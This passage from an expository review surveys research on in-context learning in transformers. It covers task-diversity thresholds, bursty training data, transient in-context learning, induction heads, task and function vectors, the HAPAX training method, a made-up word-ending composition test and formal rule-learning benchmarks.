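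Raventós and colleagues describe the new tasks as "fundamentally new", which seems generous, because they are all linear functions drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. The network succeeds on mappings it didn't see in training, but the test covers only this one family of functions.

### Scrambled digits

Kirsch and colleagues found a similar transition, with somewhat broader generalization. They made their tasks from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by multiplying the pixels of every image by a random matrix and shuffling which label goes with which digit. Each combination of matrix and shuffle is a new task. A transformer read labelled examples from one task and predicted the label of the next image.

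With few training tasks, the transformer gave the right labels almost at once and did not improve as it read more examples, so it had memorised the tasks. With more tasks, it improved as it read the prompt, but only on tasks from its training. Once there were at least $2^{13}$ (8,192) tasks and the network was large enough, it also improved on new scramblings and on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images.

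The transformer, trained only on scrambled digits and given 99 examples in the prompt, correctly classified 74% of newly scrambled digits and 62% of clothing images. A conventional network that took a gradient step after each example reached 70% and 51%. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs with ten classes, the transformer reached 19%, against 10% for guessing. So the procedure also worked on other images, but it learned little from 99 photographs.

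The variety in these tasks was artificial, since they all came from one dataset. Architecture also mattered. An LSTM reached only 25% on the digits. Across several architectures, accuracy depended more on how much information a network could carry forward from earlier examples than on its number of parameters. Transformers can carry forward more because they keep a separate set of vectors for every token in the prompt.

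### Properties of ordinary text

In both of these studies, the network had to infer its task from the prompt. A network trained on ordinary text has less need to do this, because most words keep roughly the same meaning across documents. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* which properties of such text still lead to in-context learning.

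The experiments used Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each prompt contained eight labelled drawings followed by an unlabelled one. In most experiments, each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorise the labels. In "bursty" prompts, the unlabelled character also appeared three times among the labelled drawings, so the network could instead copy its label from the prompt. In the other prompts, the characters were chosen at random.

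Chan and colleagues tested in-context learning with characters that had never appeared in training, assigning them the labels 0 and 1 at random in each prompt. They tested what the network had stored by asking about characters from training that did not appear among the prompt's examples. They varied four properties of the training data that they argue are also present in natural language.

| Property | Effect on in-context learning | Counterpart in text |
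|---|---|---|
| Burstiness | Stronger with a larger share of bursty prompts | A rare name tends to recur within one document |
| Many rare classes | Stronger as classes increased from 100 to 12,800 | Most words in a vocabulary are rare |
| Several labels per class, consistent within a prompt | Stronger with more labels | Words with several meanings, and synonyms |
| Skewed frequencies | Weaker with more skew, but moderate skew also let the network store common classes | A few words are very common |

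More variation among the drawings of a character also helped, because it made memorising harder. In-context learning needed both burstiness and a large number of classes. In these experiments, whatever strengthened it usually weakened the network's memory for labels. A language model needs both abilities, and skewed frequencies made that possible. Chan and colleagues set the probability of the class with rank $r$ proportional to

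$$\frac{1}{r^{\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha=0$, all classes are equally common, and the network learned from the prompt but stored nothing. With $\alpha=1$ and 12,800 classes, the ten most common classes make up about 29% of the data, and the class with rank 10,000 makes up about one item in 100,000. On these data, the network memorised the common classes and still learned unfamiliar ones from the prompt. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, but Chan and colleagues call this a coincidence and say that the best exponent may depend on the training set-up.

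They see these results as evidence against the claim that language models only draw on examples from their training. The results show that data with fixed labels can produce a network that handles new classes, but the task requires little more than finding a similar drawing and copying its label, which is a simple form of learning. LSTMs and plain recurrent networks never did better than guessing on this task, although an LSTM outperformed a transformer in Xie and colleagues' experiments, so the effect of architecture must depend on the task.

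### Why the ability can fade

Chan and colleagues trained for about 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained in the same setting for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning peaked and then declined, while the network slowly came to rely on stored labels. This decline occurred even when every training prompt was bursty and copying from the prompt would always have given the right answer. The training loss kept falling throughout, so the decline could not be detected from the loss alone.

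Singh and colleagues suggest that copying a label from the context is slightly less exact than recalling a stored one. Softmax attention gives every example some positive weight, so a network that looks for a matching drawing never fully excludes the wrong ones. Suppose copying gives the right label a probability of 99% and recall gives it 99.9%. Both answers are correct, but the log loss is 0.010 for copying and 0.001 for recall, so training continues to favour the stored label.

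They also found signs that the two strategies compete for space inside the network. In-context learning faded more slowly in wider networks. It lasted longer when the researchers applied weight decay to the feed-forward layers or the image encoder, where the network probably stores labels, but not when they applied it only to the attention layers. Adding more classes or moderately skewing their frequencies also delayed the decline. At the right strength, penalising large weights throughout the network seemed to prevent the decline, but then the network stored few labels or none.

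*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) adds that the strategies cooperate as well as compete, and gives a small mathematical model of the process. When the drawings in the context matched the query drawing, the rival strategy lost its long-run advantage and in-context learning persisted. Because identical drawings are easier to match, this result supports the idea that inexact matching causes in-context learning to decline.

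Singh and colleagues warn that small language models trained for very long could lose in-context learning without their developers noticing. They did not test large language models. The risk is probably smaller for those models because rare names and newly defined terms keep appearing in their training text. When a network reads a new document, it cannot already have stored what these words mean there.

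### Fit against complexity

It is still unclear why a network would learn the general method before the list if the list gives a lower loss. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, treat the choice between them as itself a Bayesian inference. They trained transformers to predict draws from urns of coloured balls, to do linear regression and to classify items. In all three settings, a weighted average of two predictors could describe the network's predictions. The memorising predictor has a prior containing only the training tasks, and the generalising predictor has as its prior the distribution those tasks came from. For regression, the memorising predictor is dMMSE and the generalising one is ridge regression.

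The weights depend on how well each predictor fits the data and how complex it is. In outline, the log odds in favour of memorising are

$$n\,(L_{\text{gen}}-L_{\text{mem}})-(C_{\text{mem}}-C_{\text{gen}}),$$

where $n$ is the amount of evidence from training so far, $L$ is a predictor's loss on the training tasks and $C$ is its complexity. Early in training $n$ is small, so complexity decides and the simpler general method wins. As evidence accumulates, the lower loss of the memorising predictor counts for more.

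Adding tasks delays the switch to memorising because it makes the memorising predictor more complex and usually reduces its advantage in loss, since a longer list of tasks resembles the full distribution more closely. Suppose that each task adds 10 units of complexity, that the general method's own complexity is negligible, and that memorising 100 tasks lowers the loss by 0.1. The switch then comes at $n=1000/0.1=10{,}000$. If there are 200 tasks and the advantage falls to 0.05, it comes at $n=2000/0.05=40{,}000$, so doubling the number of tasks quadruples the time. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted such a faster-than-proportional increase and report finding it.

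The full version of their model, which has three free parameters, predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly without any information about the weights, even under conditions that the researchers had not used to fit the parameters. However, researchers have to specify the two available strategies for the model, and nobody could write down either of them for a network trained on web text.

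Raventós and colleagues measured a related time, the point at which their small transformer came closest to ridge regression before it drifted towards the list. Below the threshold, this time grew only as about the square root of the number of functions. The two findings are compatible if longer lists slow the drift itself much more than they delay its start. The formula above is harder to reconcile with their results. Because $n$ grows without limit, the formula implies that a network eventually memorises any finite list, but Raventós and colleagues saw no sign of this in their networks above the threshold.

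### Two circuits, two thresholds

A network may be unable to store a list of tasks beyond some length. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found evidence for this by tracing what happens inside a two-layer transformer. They trained it on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states, so a table of 100 probabilities defines it.

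At first, the network predicted each state according to how often it had appeared in the prompt so far. What it did next depended on how many chains there were:

- With fewer than about 94, it learned to identify which of the training chains it was reading and used the probabilities it had stored for that chain.
- With more than 94 but fewer than about 7,000, it learned a general method that worked on new chains, then lost it again and memorised the training chains.
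- With more than about 7,000, it should keep the general method indefinitely.

The general method relied on an induction head, two attention layers that together find earlier occurrences of the current state and average what came after them. If a prompt reads "C A B A C A", the current state is A, and the earlier As were followed by B and C, so the network gives B and C a probability of one half each. This works for any chain, but only if the prompt is long enough to give reliable counts.

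For memorised chains, the network used a circuit that the researchers call a task recognition head. It turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector and averages these vectors over the whole prompt. A feed-forward layer then combines this average, the task vector, with the current state to produce the probabilities for the matching chain. When the researchers took the task vector from a sequence of one chain and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence of another, the network predicted according to the first chain. Recognition needs a shorter prompt than counting does, which is an advantage on familiar tasks.

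The threshold at 94 chains arises because an induction head and a memorising circuit compete during training. The induction head took about the same time to form however many chains there were, whereas memorising took longer with more chains. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gets more of the subsequent training, which holds back the other. To test this, Gibson and colleagues slowed the induction head's formation, which roughly doubled the threshold. They also sped up memorisation by giving part of the network the identity of the current chain, which raised the threshold about tenfold.

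The threshold of 7,000 chains is extrapolated from how much longer the network took to start memorising as the number of chains grew. A separate estimate gave about 5,000. The threshold appears to come from limited capacity. In a simplified model of the circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that turns task vectors into probabilities lowered the threshold tenfold. The network could apparently still tell more chains apart, but could not store and retrieve all their tables. This would explain why the larger networks of Raventós and colleagues tended to have higher thresholds.

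But the task recognition head can also handle tasks it has not memorised. When its task vector could hold about 100 numbers and training included enough chains, the simplified model also worked on new chains, without an induction head. When training included few chains, it recognised stored ones, even with a vector of the same size. So the same circuit can recognise or learn tasks, depending on its training data, and finding a task vector in a network does not show that the network only recognises tasks.

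### Is human text necessary?

These networks trained on random functions, scrambled images and sequences of arbitrary states rather than ordinary text, yet they learned procedures that worked on new cases. *Learning Universal Predictors* used short computer programs as training tasks, and TabPFN learns from tables after training on synthetic ones. A network evidently does not need knowledge of the world to acquire some kind of learning procedure.

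Data without meaning might also help a language model start learning. While Gibson and colleagues' network was still counting overall frequencies, its loss was almost flat, which gave little indication of what training should change. Two weak regularities in the data pushed the network towards an induction head. One was that a chain returns to its state from two steps earlier about 10.8% of the time on average, rather than the 10% expected by chance. Attending to the previous state therefore improved predictions a little, and an induction head also needs this attention, though for a different purpose. When the researchers removed this regularity, attention to the previous state developed more slowly.

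They suggest that such effects could explain earlier reports that pretraining on synthetic data unrelated to language can speed up language models. This is speculation, though Kirsch and colleagues saw something similar. Their network's loss stayed almost constant for about 35,000 steps before it began to learn from examples. When they used the same label shuffle in a fraction of each training batch, the delay disappeared. Having an easy regularity to memorise seems to have helped the network find the general procedure.

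Prior knowledge still makes learning faster. Kirsch and colleagues also replaced the raw pixels with features from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, and trained the transformer on digits as before. With about 100 examples, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was around 45%, compared with 19% from raw pixels. The pretrained features made similarities between photographs easier to recognise, so the transformer could learn more from each example. Human text presumably does the same for language tasks. As the researchers acknowledge, a procedure learned from scrambled digits is also limited to inputs and outputs of a fixed size. It therefore could not read a glossary.

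### Real text corpora

Applying these thresholds to language models would require counting the tasks in their training text. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a corpus into tasks or measure their diversity. A French glossary and a Spanish one could be two tasks or two examples of the same task. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) adds that even the overlap between pretraining data and test data is often hard to quantify.

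The thresholds do not carry over to language models either. They ranged from 94 to more than 16,000, depending on network size, the number of coefficients and weight decay. A bigger language model can store more tasks, which would raise the threshold, but a bigger corpus probably contains more tasks, and nobody knows which effect is stronger.

Word frequencies are much easier to measure than the diversity of tasks, and they are uneven in text, as item frequencies were in the data Chan and colleagues used to train models that both memorized and learned from context. If tasks are distributed as unevenly as words, a language model would probably store the common ones and learn rare ones from the prompt. This would fit the finding that random labels do little damage on familiar tasks. It is still an analogy, since tasks differ from words and the experiments used drawings.

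Variety within a family of tasks may also matter less than the number of families. However many linear functions Raventós and colleagues used in training, their networks learned only linear regression. The network that Yadlowsky and colleagues trained on lines and waves did not learn to fit the sum of the two. The clothing images are the furthest that any of these networks got from its training data, and even they were labelled images in ten classes, like the digits. A corpus could contain a million glossaries, far above any of these thresholds, and still give a model little practice in learning anything but vocabulary.

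## What happens inside a language model when it reads examples?

Nobody can list the tasks in a language model's training text, but researchers can study how the trained model processes a prompt. They read its hidden states, switch off parts of the network, and move activations (the numbers that part of the network outputs) from one prompt to another. They have worked out in some detail one mechanism that copies from the prompt and another that triggers a task the model has already learned. They understand less well how a model produces an answer that is neither stored in the model nor present in the prompt.

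### The induction head

Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel with their own queries, keys and values. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied induction heads, on which Gibson and colleagues' small transformer also relied, in models trained on ordinary text. Suppose a model has read the tokens "zim ka dol zim". An induction head makes it predict "ka" as follows:

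1. In an earlier layer, a helper called a previous-token head adds to each position some information about the token before it. The position of "ka" now records that it follows "zim", and the position of "dol" that it follows "ka".
2. At the last "zim", the induction head's query looks for positions that follow a "zim". The best match is the position of "ka".
3. The value at that position identifies the token "ka", and the head's output makes "ka" more probable as the next token.

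This works for any two tokens, even ones that never occurred together in training, so the head is applying a very simple learning procedure to the prompt rather than using a memorised table of which words follow which.

Some of these heads also match tokens that are similar but not identical. Olsson and colleagues gave a model with 13 billion parameters lines such as "June grape: 1", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At the colon, where the model predicts the number, one head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same kind. Copying the number from those lines is again the nearest-neighbour method, using a measure of similarity learned in pretraining.

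### Correlation and ablation

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning without choosing any tasks by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. Early in training, the difference was below 0.15 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). It jumped to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period, and one-layer models, which cannot form them, showed no such jump.

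The predictions changed as expected if induction heads were responsible. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" when the name reappeared. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

This pattern held across many models, but it is a correlation. Olsson and colleagues point out that the models may have learned to combine layers at this stage, which would let induction heads and other mechanisms form at the same time. They therefore also ran an experiment in which they changed the architecture so that each key could include information from the previous token, which lets a single layer do what an induction head does. One-layer models then made the jump too, and deeper models made it earlier.

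In another experiment, the researchers removed individual heads from trained models (ablation). In small models that consist only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning depended on induction heads, which is strong evidence that these heads cause most of it. The results were only suggestive for small models that also had feed-forward layers. The researchers did not ablate the full-size models, so the evidence for those is circumstantial.

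Measuring in-context learning by how much better a model predicts later tokens is also a problem, because the model can improve just by copying names and phrases. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that removing induction heads harmed in-context learning less than removing a mostly separate group called function-vector heads. Some function-vector heads behave like induction heads early in training and change later. Removing any heads may do some harm, so these experiments need a control. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) describes removing an equal number of random heads for comparison.

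### Moving a task from one prompt to another

If a model infers the task from the demonstrations and then applies it to the new input, some of its hidden states should represent the task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) tested this in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* by moving a hidden state between prompts. For example, they might give the model "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and save its hidden state at the last arrow in a middle layer. They would then run the model on "Corn →", with no demonstrations, and replace the hidden state at the arrow with the saved one. If the model outputs "Yellow", the saved vector must have conveyed the task. The vector cannot contain the answer for corn, because the first prompt used plum as a dummy input.

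In symbols, they split the model's prediction from the demonstrations $D$ and the new input $x'$ into two parts:

$$T(D,x')\approx f(x';v),\qquad v=A(D).$$

The early layers compute the task vector $v$, and the later layers apply it. Across 18 tasks, including translation, plurals and capital cities, inserting this vector into a prompt without demonstrations kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary prompting. Without demonstrations or a vector, the models reached only 10–20% accuracy. The vector could also override demonstrations. When the prompt showed verbs in the past tense but the inserted vector came from a prompt with "-ing" forms, LLaMA gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

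Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task information to particular attention heads. They first averaged each head's output $\bar a_h$ at the end of many correct prompts for one task. Then they shuffled the labels in the prompts, which made the model less likely to give the right answer $y$, and replaced the output of one head at a time with its average. The effect of a head $h$ is the probability this restores:

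$$p(y\mid\text{shuffled prompt, }a_h\leftarrow\bar a_h)-p(y\mid\text{shuffled prompt}).$$

Todd and colleagues picked the ten of GPT-J's 448 attention heads with the largest average effect across tasks. The sum of these heads' average outputs for a given task is that task's function vector. Adding this vector to a hidden state about a third of the way through the network raised GPT-J's accuracy without demonstrations from 5.5% to 57.5% on six tasks. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, with vectors built from 100 heads, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the models could answer with ten demonstrations.

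The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. With the vector for antonyms, GPT-J completed phrases like "The word 'x' means" with the opposite of x 55% of the time, compared with 1.5% without the vector.

### A pointer or a set of parameters?

These results look like task recognition. The words in the test questions need not appear in the demonstrations, so a correct French translation has to come from the model's weights. Todd and colleagues write that a function vector triggers a procedure instead of carrying it out. As evidence, they found that the vectors had much less effect when added in late layers, where little of the network remains to run the procedure.

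But a vector could also describe a new mapping. For example, 20 coefficients are enough to describe a linear function of 20 numbers, and Akyürek and colleagues recovered such coefficients from the hidden states of a small transformer. In Gibson and colleagues' experiments, a circuit that uses task vectors could handle chains it had never seen. The vectors in language models may therefore contain parameters that the early layers fitted to the examples, but experiments on familiar tasks such as naming capitals cannot show this.

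Function vectors are particularly unsuitable for finding new mappings because each one is an average over many prompts. If "foo" means positive in half of the prompts and negative in the other half, the average contains no information about which meaning applies in a given prompt. Hendel and colleagues' task vectors do not have this limitation because each comes from a single prompt, but the researchers tested them only on simple, familiar tasks with one-token answers.

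Todd and colleagues also tried tasks that combine two operations. In one, the model reads a list of countries and has to name the capital of the last one. They extracted a vector for this directly, and also built one from the vectors of simpler tasks:

$$v_{\text{last capital}}=v_{\text{last copy}}+v_{\text{first capital}}-v_{\text{first copy}}.$$

The table shows GPT-J's accuracy on some of these tasks.

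| Operation on the last word of a list | Ten demonstrations | Extracted vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise it | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Name the country's capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Give the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Give the plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Give the opposite | 25% | 2% | 7% |

On capital cities, the combined vector did better than ten demonstrations, so the model can do some tasks that it fails to infer from examples. On the past tense and the plural, a single vector reproduced only a small part of the demonstrations' effect. The model apparently uses the rest of the prompt in a way that one vector does not capture, though a better extraction method might capture more.

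*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) offers a possible reason for such limits. It conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations. If so, the vector might carry about as much information as one typical example, which is enough to indicate a known task but not to convey a long list of arbitrary pairs.

When no stored task fits, the signs of recognition can disappear. Zhao and colleagues decoded a hidden state from a prompt about capitals and found that the word "capital" ranked first. When they replaced the city names with "foo" and "bar", the word vanished from the top ranks. The altered prompt contained only two countries with unrelated labels, so it gave the model no rule to learn. On real classification tasks, when the models did not recognise the task and none of the examples resembled the question, they tended to repeat the first example's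 label.

### Training without a reward for copying

If induction heads underlie all in-context learning, a model that never learns to copy should not be able to name capitals from examples. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* with a training method they call HAPAX. Whenever a sequence of two or more tokens recurred within a context, they left all the repeated tokens except the first out of the loss. This excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens. The one-billion-parameter model still received all the text as input, but predicting the excluded tokens did not lower its loss.

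The model became much worse at copying. It was 66% less accurate than a normally trained model at continuing a repeated random sequence. Only one of its 128 attention heads ever scored above 80% on a test of induction-like attention, compared with 12 in the normal model.

The HAPAX model could still do tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt. Sahin and colleagues compared the models on 34 of these, such as naming capitals and translating words. The HAPAX model did better on 13 of the 22 tasks with a statistically significant difference. In tasks with few possible answers, though, the demonstrations may happen to include the right one. When the researchers excluded prompts where this happened, the HAPAX model did better on 26 of 28. Function-vector heads still developed, and they still mattered for these tasks.

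The experiment also casts doubt on Olsson and colleagues' measure. On tokens that a model could not predict by copying, the normally trained model showed no sudden jump and did about as well as the HAPAX model. The jump therefore seems to mark when a model learns to copy, rather than when it acquires in-context learning in general.

HAPAX did not remove induction heads completely. A stricter version also excluded tokens that resembled earlier ones, 52.5% of the total. It beat the normal model on only 7 of 24 tasks under standard conditions, but on 16 of 26 when the answer was absent from the prompt. Sahin and colleagues note that this version also discards useful training signal unrelated to copying.

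These results mostly concern familiar tasks, which a model can do by recognising them. A model can only get arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" from the prompt, so tasks with those labels are not among those on which HAPAX did well. On tasks that require extracting the answer from the prompt, the HAPAX models did worse in nearly every case where the difference was significant. Copying therefore still seems useful for learning a new task, even if a model doesn't need it to recognise a familiar one.

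### Copying or composing

A model that has learned a rule from its prompt should be able to produce an answer that neither its training nor the prompt contains. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a test for this using made-up words and endings. A prompt in their format might read:

```
small dal = dal-ep
big mirn = mirn-os
one tuv = tuv-ka
many lesh = lesh-im
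small one rop = rop-ep-ka
small many fid = fid-ep-im
big one zan = zan-os-ka
big many kel =
```

The answer is "kel-os-im", since "-os" means big and "-im" means many. A model that copies both endings from the closest example, "big one zan", would write "kel-os-ka". The words and endings change in every prompt, so a model cannot have memorised them.

Yang and colleagues tested 17 models with up to 13 billion parameters. They measured each model's tendency to copy by dividing the probability of the copied form by the combined probability of the copied and correct forms. This share was at least 70% in six models, at most 30% in eight, and in between in the other three.

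| Model | Copied form's share | Correct form ranked first of four | Correct form written without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 75% | 5% | 1% |
| Pythia 12B | 80% | 7% | 3% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 21% | 69% | 30% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9% | 86% | 43% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 100% | 93% |

Size does not explain these differences, since Pythia 12B copies and the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B usually does not. Six models copied, including all five Pythia models. This matters because researchers often use Pythia's public training checkpoints to study how abilities develop. Niu and colleagues follow these checkpoints, and Yang and colleagues list that study among those that found strategies between repetition and exact use of a rule. Newer models may rely more on the rule.

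To find out which part of the prompt determined the answer, Yang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to selected words at the point where it answers. In Pythia 2.8B, the copied form was typically about eight times as probable as the correct one. After they blocked the ending of the closest example, the correct form became about 13 times as probable. Qwen3 8B strongly preferred the correct form. After they blocked the word in the question that asked for "many" or its equivalent, the copied form became about 4.5 times as probable as the correct one. So the answer depended mainly on the example in Pythia and on the question in Qwen3.

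In OLMo-2 7B, this change happened during pretraining, long before it showed in the answers. The word in the question became more influential than the closest example between 336 and 630 billion tokens. By then the model could already produce each ending separately. Its accuracy on the four options rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it wrote the correct form in 15% of cases only at about 3.6 trillion. The jump that Olsson and colleagues saw came after at most 5 billion tokens, about 1/300 of what OLMo-2 needed to rise above chance. With short codes instead of made-up words, OLMo-2 did better than chance from about 143 billion tokens, so the timing depends on the format. Even so, induction heads alone are evidently not enough for this task.

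Reducing the tendency to copy was not enough either. Yang and colleagues trained a small model so that ten of its attention heads stopped attending to the closest example, but it still could not write the correct form. Practice worked much better. They replaced 3% of the text in further pretraining with artificial documents that defined endings and then tested combinations of them. A model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote the correct form 56% of the time after only 50 million tokens, and almost always by the end of training. Real passages that defined a term and later used it had no such effect.

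The skills the models learned from this practice transferred poorly to other tasks. Larger models trained on the same documents did not reliably improve on other tests of composition. Another set of exercises, each with a label's definition followed by a question about it, made a model 17.6 percentage points more accurate at classifying questions with made-up labels but did not help with the word endings. A general learner should have transferred more between the two kinds of exercise. These models seem instead to acquire several separate ways of using a prompt.

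### Lookup, computation and larger models

When a model names a country's capital after a few examples, it largely looks up the answer in its weights, and the examples only select the task. The early layers still have to compute what the examples have in common. An induction head takes the answer from the prompt, so it depends much less on stored knowledge, but it can only return something that already appears in the prompt.

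The word endings are the clearest case of computation over the examples. Neither the weights nor any single line of the prompt contains "kel-os-im", so a model that writes it must have combined two mappings it learned from the prompt. Joining endings to a word may well be familiar to the model, since many human languages do it. The model would then be applying an old procedure to new data, as linear regression does, which still fits the definition of a learning algorithm, though a narrow one. But Yang and colleagues did not find a small circuit that combines the mappings. Disabling the five heads that most favoured an answer had far less effect than blocking a word, so the computation is probably spread across many parts of the network.

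It is uncertain how much of this applies to frontier models. Todd and colleagues found function vectors in models from 6 to 70 billion parameters, so that mechanism, at least, persists over a tenfold increase in size. The HAPAX experiment used models with a billion parameters and relatively little training. Since Qwen3 8B almost solves the word-ending task, a frontier model probably would too, but researchers could not tell from its answer which mechanism it had used. Outside researchers cannot run these interventions on commercial models with secret weights, although they could on the largest open-weight models. Frontier models also often reason in writing before they answer, so they could write down "big means -os" and "many means -im" and then join the two endings, which is easier than finding the answer in a single forward pass.

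## Can language models learn invented rules from examples?

To test whether a language model can learn something new from examples, researchers have to invent a rule that is new to the model. A single new rule is easy to invent, but it may still belong to a familiar type. A linear function with 20 random coefficients, each given to several decimal places, almost certainly appears nowhere in the training text, but other linear functions appear there very often, along with explanations of how to fit them. The word endings that Yang and colleagues made up are also new examples of a familiar type.

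A model that gets the new function right has learned something, but its procedure may work only for this family of rules. Researchers can test how widely the procedure applies by varying the rules widely, removing familiar words and seeing where the model starts to fail.

Early results were mixed. Vacareanu and colleagues (2024) gave models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 pairs of inputs and numerical outputs, and found that some predicted new outputs about as well as standard methods such as random forests. Mirchandani and colleagues (2023) found that models could continue abstract patterns of symbols, and kept part of this ability when random tokens replaced the symbols. Wu and colleagues (2024) changed the rules of familiar tasks, for example by asking for addition in base nine. The models could still do some of these tasks, but clearly less well than the usual versions. A general procedure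 for addition would only have to carry at nine instead of ten, so the drop suggests that much of the skill was tied to base ten. However, the prompts stated the change in words, so the study tested adapting a known procedure more than learning from examples.

### Nine formal tasks

A much larger test came from de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*. It starts from a standard definition in learning theory, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A learner $f$ sees examples of a rule whose inputs come from some distribution $P$. In de Wynter's version, it has learned the rule if it also does well on a dataset $E$ from any other distribution $Q$ over the same kind of input:

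$$\Pr[\text{error}(f,E)\le\epsilon]\ge 1-\delta.$$

The error is the share of wrong answers, and $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are small tolerances. The definition does not restrict how the learner works, so a learner need not change any weights. De Wynter therefore concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning.

This argument, like the definition from Kirsch and colleagues, shows only that in-context learning has the right form. De Wynter acknowledges that experiments must determine whether a model meets the bound for a particular rule. Wies and colleagues proved a guarantee that holds even when the prompt looks very different from pretraining text, but only for tasks in the pretraining mixture.

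Requiring success under any $Q$ is also stricter than the ordinary PAC definition, in which the test inputs come from the same distribution as the examples. Many conventional methods would fail the stricter version, including the simple classifiers in this study, which also got worse on shifted inputs in every task but one.

The study tested four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. Each made 1.89 million predictions on nine tasks, with between 0 and 100 examples in the prompt. Some prompts described the task, some contained only examples, and some had a description in which random words replaced the real ones. The inputs contained as little ordinary language as possible, and one task used strings built from symbols such as "gfx" and "ltintprk". De Wynter deliberately made 5% of the labels wrong, so a model that had learned a rule should score about 95%.

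The table gives the best accuracy in percent, averaged over the models, for any meaningful prompt and for prompts with a random-word description. Guessing gives about 50% on every task except the sum task. The last column gives the best result from three simple classifiers, which de Wynter trained for five of the tasks.

| Task | Question | Best prompt | Random-word description | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
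| Parity | Does a binary string have an even number of zeros? | 80 | 80 | 95 |
| Pattern matching | Does a string contain "abcabb"? | 94 | 92 | 87 |
| Reversal | Is the second part of a string the first part backwards? | 61 | 51 | 72 |
| Stack | Do these push and pop operations produce this string? | 73 | 56 | 72 |
| Vending machine (check) | Is this final balance correct? | 81 | 78 | 84 |
| Vending machine (sum) | What is the final balance? | 16 | 8 | – |
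| Maze (complete) | Do these moves join two parts of a path? | 77 | 74 | – |
| Maze (solve) | Do these moves lead from the start to the exit? | 63 | 54 | – |
| Hamiltonian path | Does this path visit every point of a graph once? | 89 | 68 | – |

The column for random-word descriptions best shows what the models learned from examples, because there they could get the rule only from the examples. On parity, pattern matching, the balance check and completing a maze, the models did far better than guessing and almost as well as with a proper description, so they learned something about these rules from at most 100 examples. On reversal, the stack and solving a maze, they scored only 51% to 56%. The best prompts for those three tasks described what to do, and they scored 9 to 17 points higher because of the description or written working.

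### More examples and shifted inputs

Accuracy rose with the number of examples for every style of prompt and usually peaked at 50 or 100, where the four models also performed more alike. Part of this rise came from learning the answer format rather than the rule, because de Wynter counted any answer in the wrong format as an error. With two examples and no instruction, average accuracy on five of the yes-or-no tasks was between 9% and 22%, far below what guessing would achieve, so the models were mostly failing to produce a valid answer.

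GPT-4o did at least as well on average when every example in the prompt had a negative label. A learner can hardly work out a rule from negative examples alone, so the descriptions probably account for much of GPT-4o's average score. This is consistent with the results for random-word descriptions, but it means that averages over all prompts overstate how much the models learned from examples.

De Wynter tested robustness with five test sets that differed more and more from the examples. In pattern matching, the strings grew from about 40 characters to 179. Accuracy fell under every ordinary prompt, and fell most with chain-of-thought prompts, which have the model write out its steps. De Wynter therefore calls in-context learning brittle. But the reported slopes are modest, and they show very little brittleness except with chain of thought. If the slopes are in percentage points per test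 set, as seems likely, accuracy fell by an average of 0.6 points from one set to the next, or 2.4 points from the first to the last. The total drop would be 5.6 points with chain of thought, and nearly 11 for GPT-4o with chain of thought.

The comparison with simple classifiers does not show whether they or language models learn better. The classifiers beat the average language model on three of five tasks, but they had trained on 2,000 examples. The best language model, given at most 100, still beat the classifier on four of the five, for instance by 92% to 72% on the stack task. However, the language models also had a description of the task, which the classifiers could not read.

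de Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a weak form of learning with limited generality, mainly because accuracy varied so much between related tasks. Pattern matching and solving a maze are both tasks for a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory, yet the best averages were 31 points apart. Two tasks in the same mathematical class can be very unequal in difficulty, however. An automaton needs only seven states to find "abcabb", whereas the maze task requires the model to read a drawing of more than 400 characters. The unevenness is evidence against a learner that handles all such rules equally well, but hardly any learning method does.

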